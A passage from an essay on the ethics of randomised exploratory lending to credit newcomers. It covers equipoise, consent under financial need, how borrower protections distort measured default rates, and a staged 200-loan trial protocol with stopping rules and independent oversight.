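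These studies are only a loose guide to lending, because they mostly compare options that people find acceptable. Unlike a fridge reminder, a loan with a one-in-five chance of default may do harm. The defenders are right that a lender should have to justify refusing newcomers as well as lending to them. But calling the refusal an experiment is a stretch, since it produces no results.

### Equipoise, and who has it

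Medical ethics has a test for when chance may decide a person's treatment. Picchio traces its history in *What Role Should Equipoise Play in Experimental Development Economics?* In 1974 Charles Fried proposed that doctors could enrol patients in a randomised trial only if they were genuinely uncertain which treatment was better, a state known as equipoise. Critics objected that doctors usually lean one way, and that the first few results would end the uncertainty. In 1987 Benjamin Freedman applied the test to the profession instead of the individual doctor. He considered a trial acceptable if experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better and the trial can be expected to settle the question.

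This test rests partly on doctors' duty to give their patients the best accepted treatment, and lenders have no equivalent professional duty. Picchio argues that a version of equipoise can still show that randomisation is fair in some economic trials. 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, explains that randomisation is fair when informed people disagree about which policy is best, because nobody can expect to be worse off for joining the trial. It adds that scarcity also weakens the objection to withholding a benefit at random. In a Kenyan trial of subsidised mosquito nets that Picchio discusses, the obvious worry is about people who did not get the subsidy, whereas in exploratory lending the people randomly chosen to receive loans may be the ones harmed.

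For an applicant, the choice is between a loan and no loan. Let p be their chance of default, b the benefit of a loan they repay, and h the harm of a default. The loan is better for them if

(1 − p) × b > p × h

so h must be less than b × (1 − p) / p.

| Chance of default | The loan is better if a default does less harm than |
|---|---|
| 12% | 7.3 times the benefit of a repaid loan |
| 20% | 4 times |
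| 28.5%, as on South Africa's exploratory loans | 2.5 times |
| 50% | the same as the benefit |
| 75%, about Monedo's rate among would-be refusals | a third of the benefit |

Informed people could disagree about the first three rows, because nobody has measured h well and the South African borrowers gained on average. It is hard to see how they could disagree about the last row unless default were a minor inconvenience, which it was not for Kenya's blacklisted borrowers. Equipoise can therefore hold for someone the lender refuses only because it would lose money on them, but it is very unlikely to hold for someone who will probably default.

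The model might be wrong about that person. People could reasonably disagree about whether a loan would help Rosa, whose interval is 9% to 31%. If an applicant's interval ran from 60% to 90%, the lender would be unsure of the exact risk but would have little doubt that the loan was a bad idea.

Freedman's requirement that a trial be able to settle the question also rules out some experiments that look cautious. For example, the proposal to approve 2% of refused newcomers would expose six people a year to default and yield almost no information.

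### Consent under financial need

Asking permission protects people less when they badly need the money. *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, a study of cancer patients, describes how those with few treatments left accept random assignment for the chance of a new drug, while those with an established treatment tend to see it as a loss of care. Newcomers whom mainstream lenders refuse also have few alternatives, so most would probably agree to enter a draw for a loan.

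The consent of a borrower in need still counts for something. Another option can help them, and it would be strange to withhold it out of respect for their autonomy. But according to the IMF article, lenders can exploit their advantage in knowledge, wealth and power. If a borrower would accept almost any terms, their agreement is poor evidence that the terms are fair. The lender therefore needs to limit the risk as well as disclose it.

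A lender cannot rely on a warning to deter people who should not borrow. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on phone loans in Malawi, where telling borrowers more about the high fees and the risks of default increased demand. Borrowers may have expected the fees and risks to be even higher.

### Protections that change the answer

A lender can protect borrowers by making exploratory loans smaller or cheaper, absorbing more of the losses, or keeping defaults off credit files. But people repay partly because of what they stand to gain or lose, so the default rate on loans with these protections may differ from the rate on ordinary loans.

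Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, measured how much incentives affect repayment. In 2003, a large South African lender mailed offers to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records, and 4,348 took out a loan. Once the paperwork was complete, branch managers told a randomly chosen 47% of clients that they would keep the same low interest rate on any further loans for a year if they stayed in good standing. The discount averaged 3.5 percentage points a month. Borrowers had already accepted their loans, so the promise could not have affected who borrowed.

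Borrowers promised a lower future rate defaulted 13% to 21% less than the average, depending on the measure. For example, the share of accounts in collection averaged 12%, and the promise lowered it by 2.5 percentage points. Each extra percentage point off the future monthly rate cut default by about 4%.

An effect this large could mislead our lender. Suppose 15% of newcomers would default on ordinary terms, which is above the break-even rate of 14.3%. If the lender attached a similar promise to its exploratory loans, it would see a default rate of 12% or 13% and conclude that newcomers were profitable. It would start to lose money once it withdrew the promise. Removing a penalty could cause the opposite mistake. If 12% would default on ordinary terms, and a promise not to report defaults raised that rate by a fifth, it would be 14.4% and the lender would keep refusing newcomers. That increase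 is only a guess, because the experiment did not test weaker penalties and its borrowers had all repaid before.

Lower prices seem to distort the results much less. Some borrowers in the experiment accepted the advertised rate and then learned that their current loan would cost less. Each percentage point cut from the monthly rate reduced the time they spent in arrears by about 3%, and that result was only marginally significant. A lender could therefore cut the price after the borrower has accepted the usual one, which also avoids attracting different applicants. Cutting the rate from 11.75% to 7.75% a month would have saved a South African borrower 160 rand on a four-month loan of 1,000 rand.

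Forgiving the debts of people who default is harder. Borrowers who know about it in advance may start to see the loan as a gift. Keeping it secret makes the repayment data more reliable, but a frightened borrower may still skip meals or take a payday loan to repay.

Keeping the loans off credit files would protect borrowers who default, but it would also stop those who repay from building a good record. In a trial of 451 loans with a 12% default rate, 54 people would avoid a bad mark and 397 would miss out on a good one. The lender could report only the repaid loans, but other lenders would then learn from records with the defaults removed. A better compromise is to report both repaid loans and defaults, after giving anyone who falls behind time to agree a repayment plan.

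Letting applicants opt in changes who takes part. Suppose 40% of newcomers join the pool and 18% of them would default, compared with 8% of those who stay out. The default rate for all newcomers is 12%, but the lender sees only the pool's 18% and may refuse them all.

These distortions matter most if the lender later drops the protection. If it keeps the same notice, repayment plans and reporting rules for its ordinary loans to newcomers, the trial measures the default rate it will face. The lender could instead vary one protection at random and measure the effect, as Karlan and Zinman did. But to have a good chance of detecting a 17% fall in the default rate, from 12% to about 10%, it would need about 3,700 loans with the protection and as many without.

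### A protocol for 200 loans

Suppose our lender makes six-month loans and counts a borrower as in default once they are 90 days overdue. It then knows each loan's result after about nine months.

The lender checks each newcomer's income, rent and debts, and gives an ordinary loan to anyone who qualifies on that evidence. It excludes people whose chance of default it puts above 25% or whose instalments would take more than 10% of their income. (In South Africa, Karlan and Zinman's figures imply that a typical instalment took about 15% of gross income.) Everyone else can choose to enter a draw after reading this notice:

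> Under our usual rule, we would refuse your application, because we have lent to few people with a short credit history here. Of 50 such borrowers, 10 did not repay. We are making some loans to find out whether our rule is wrong. If you join, a computer will choose at random whether you get a loan, and your chance will be one in two. If you borrow and do not repay, you will still owe the money. We will offer you a repayment plan, and if you do not keep to it, we will report the default to credit bureaus. If you repay, we will report that too. Saying no will not affect any later application.

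Before anyone signs, staff ask them to explain the risk in their own words. The price is no higher than for an ordinary loan, and there are no late fees. If 200 of the 300 newcomers each year pass the checks and join, the lender makes 100 exploratory loans a year. It stops as follows:

1. After 50 loans, it pauses until it has all the results. If ten or more borrowers have defaulted, the trial ends.
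2. Otherwise it makes up to 150 more loans, but stops at once if total defaults reach 29.
3. If it completes all 200 loans with 28 defaults or fewer, it opens ordinary lending to similar newcomers on the same terms.

| | True default rate 12% | True default rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trial ends after 50 loans | 7% | 84% |
| Average number of defaults | about 23 | about 19 |
| Defaults in a fixed trial of 451 loans | 54 | 113 |
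| Chance that ordinary lending opens | about 80% | almost none |

The smaller trial has a one-in-five chance of turning away a group that is safe enough. The lender can tolerate a less precise estimate than 451 loans would give, because if it accepts newcomers by mistake, it will see the problem in its ordinary repayment records. The full trial takes about three and a half years, including the pauses.

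A committee outside the lending team should count the defaults and have the power to stop the trial. Picchio notes that in medicine, independent committees see the interim results and keep them from the researchers. A lender has a similar reason to keep them from branch staff, who might turn away applicants chosen by the draw after a bad month. The committee should also interview borrowers who are repaying on time, and halt new loans if many are going hungry or borrowing elsewhere to make their payments. If the trial ends early, existing borrowers keep the terms they agreed to, including the repayment plans.
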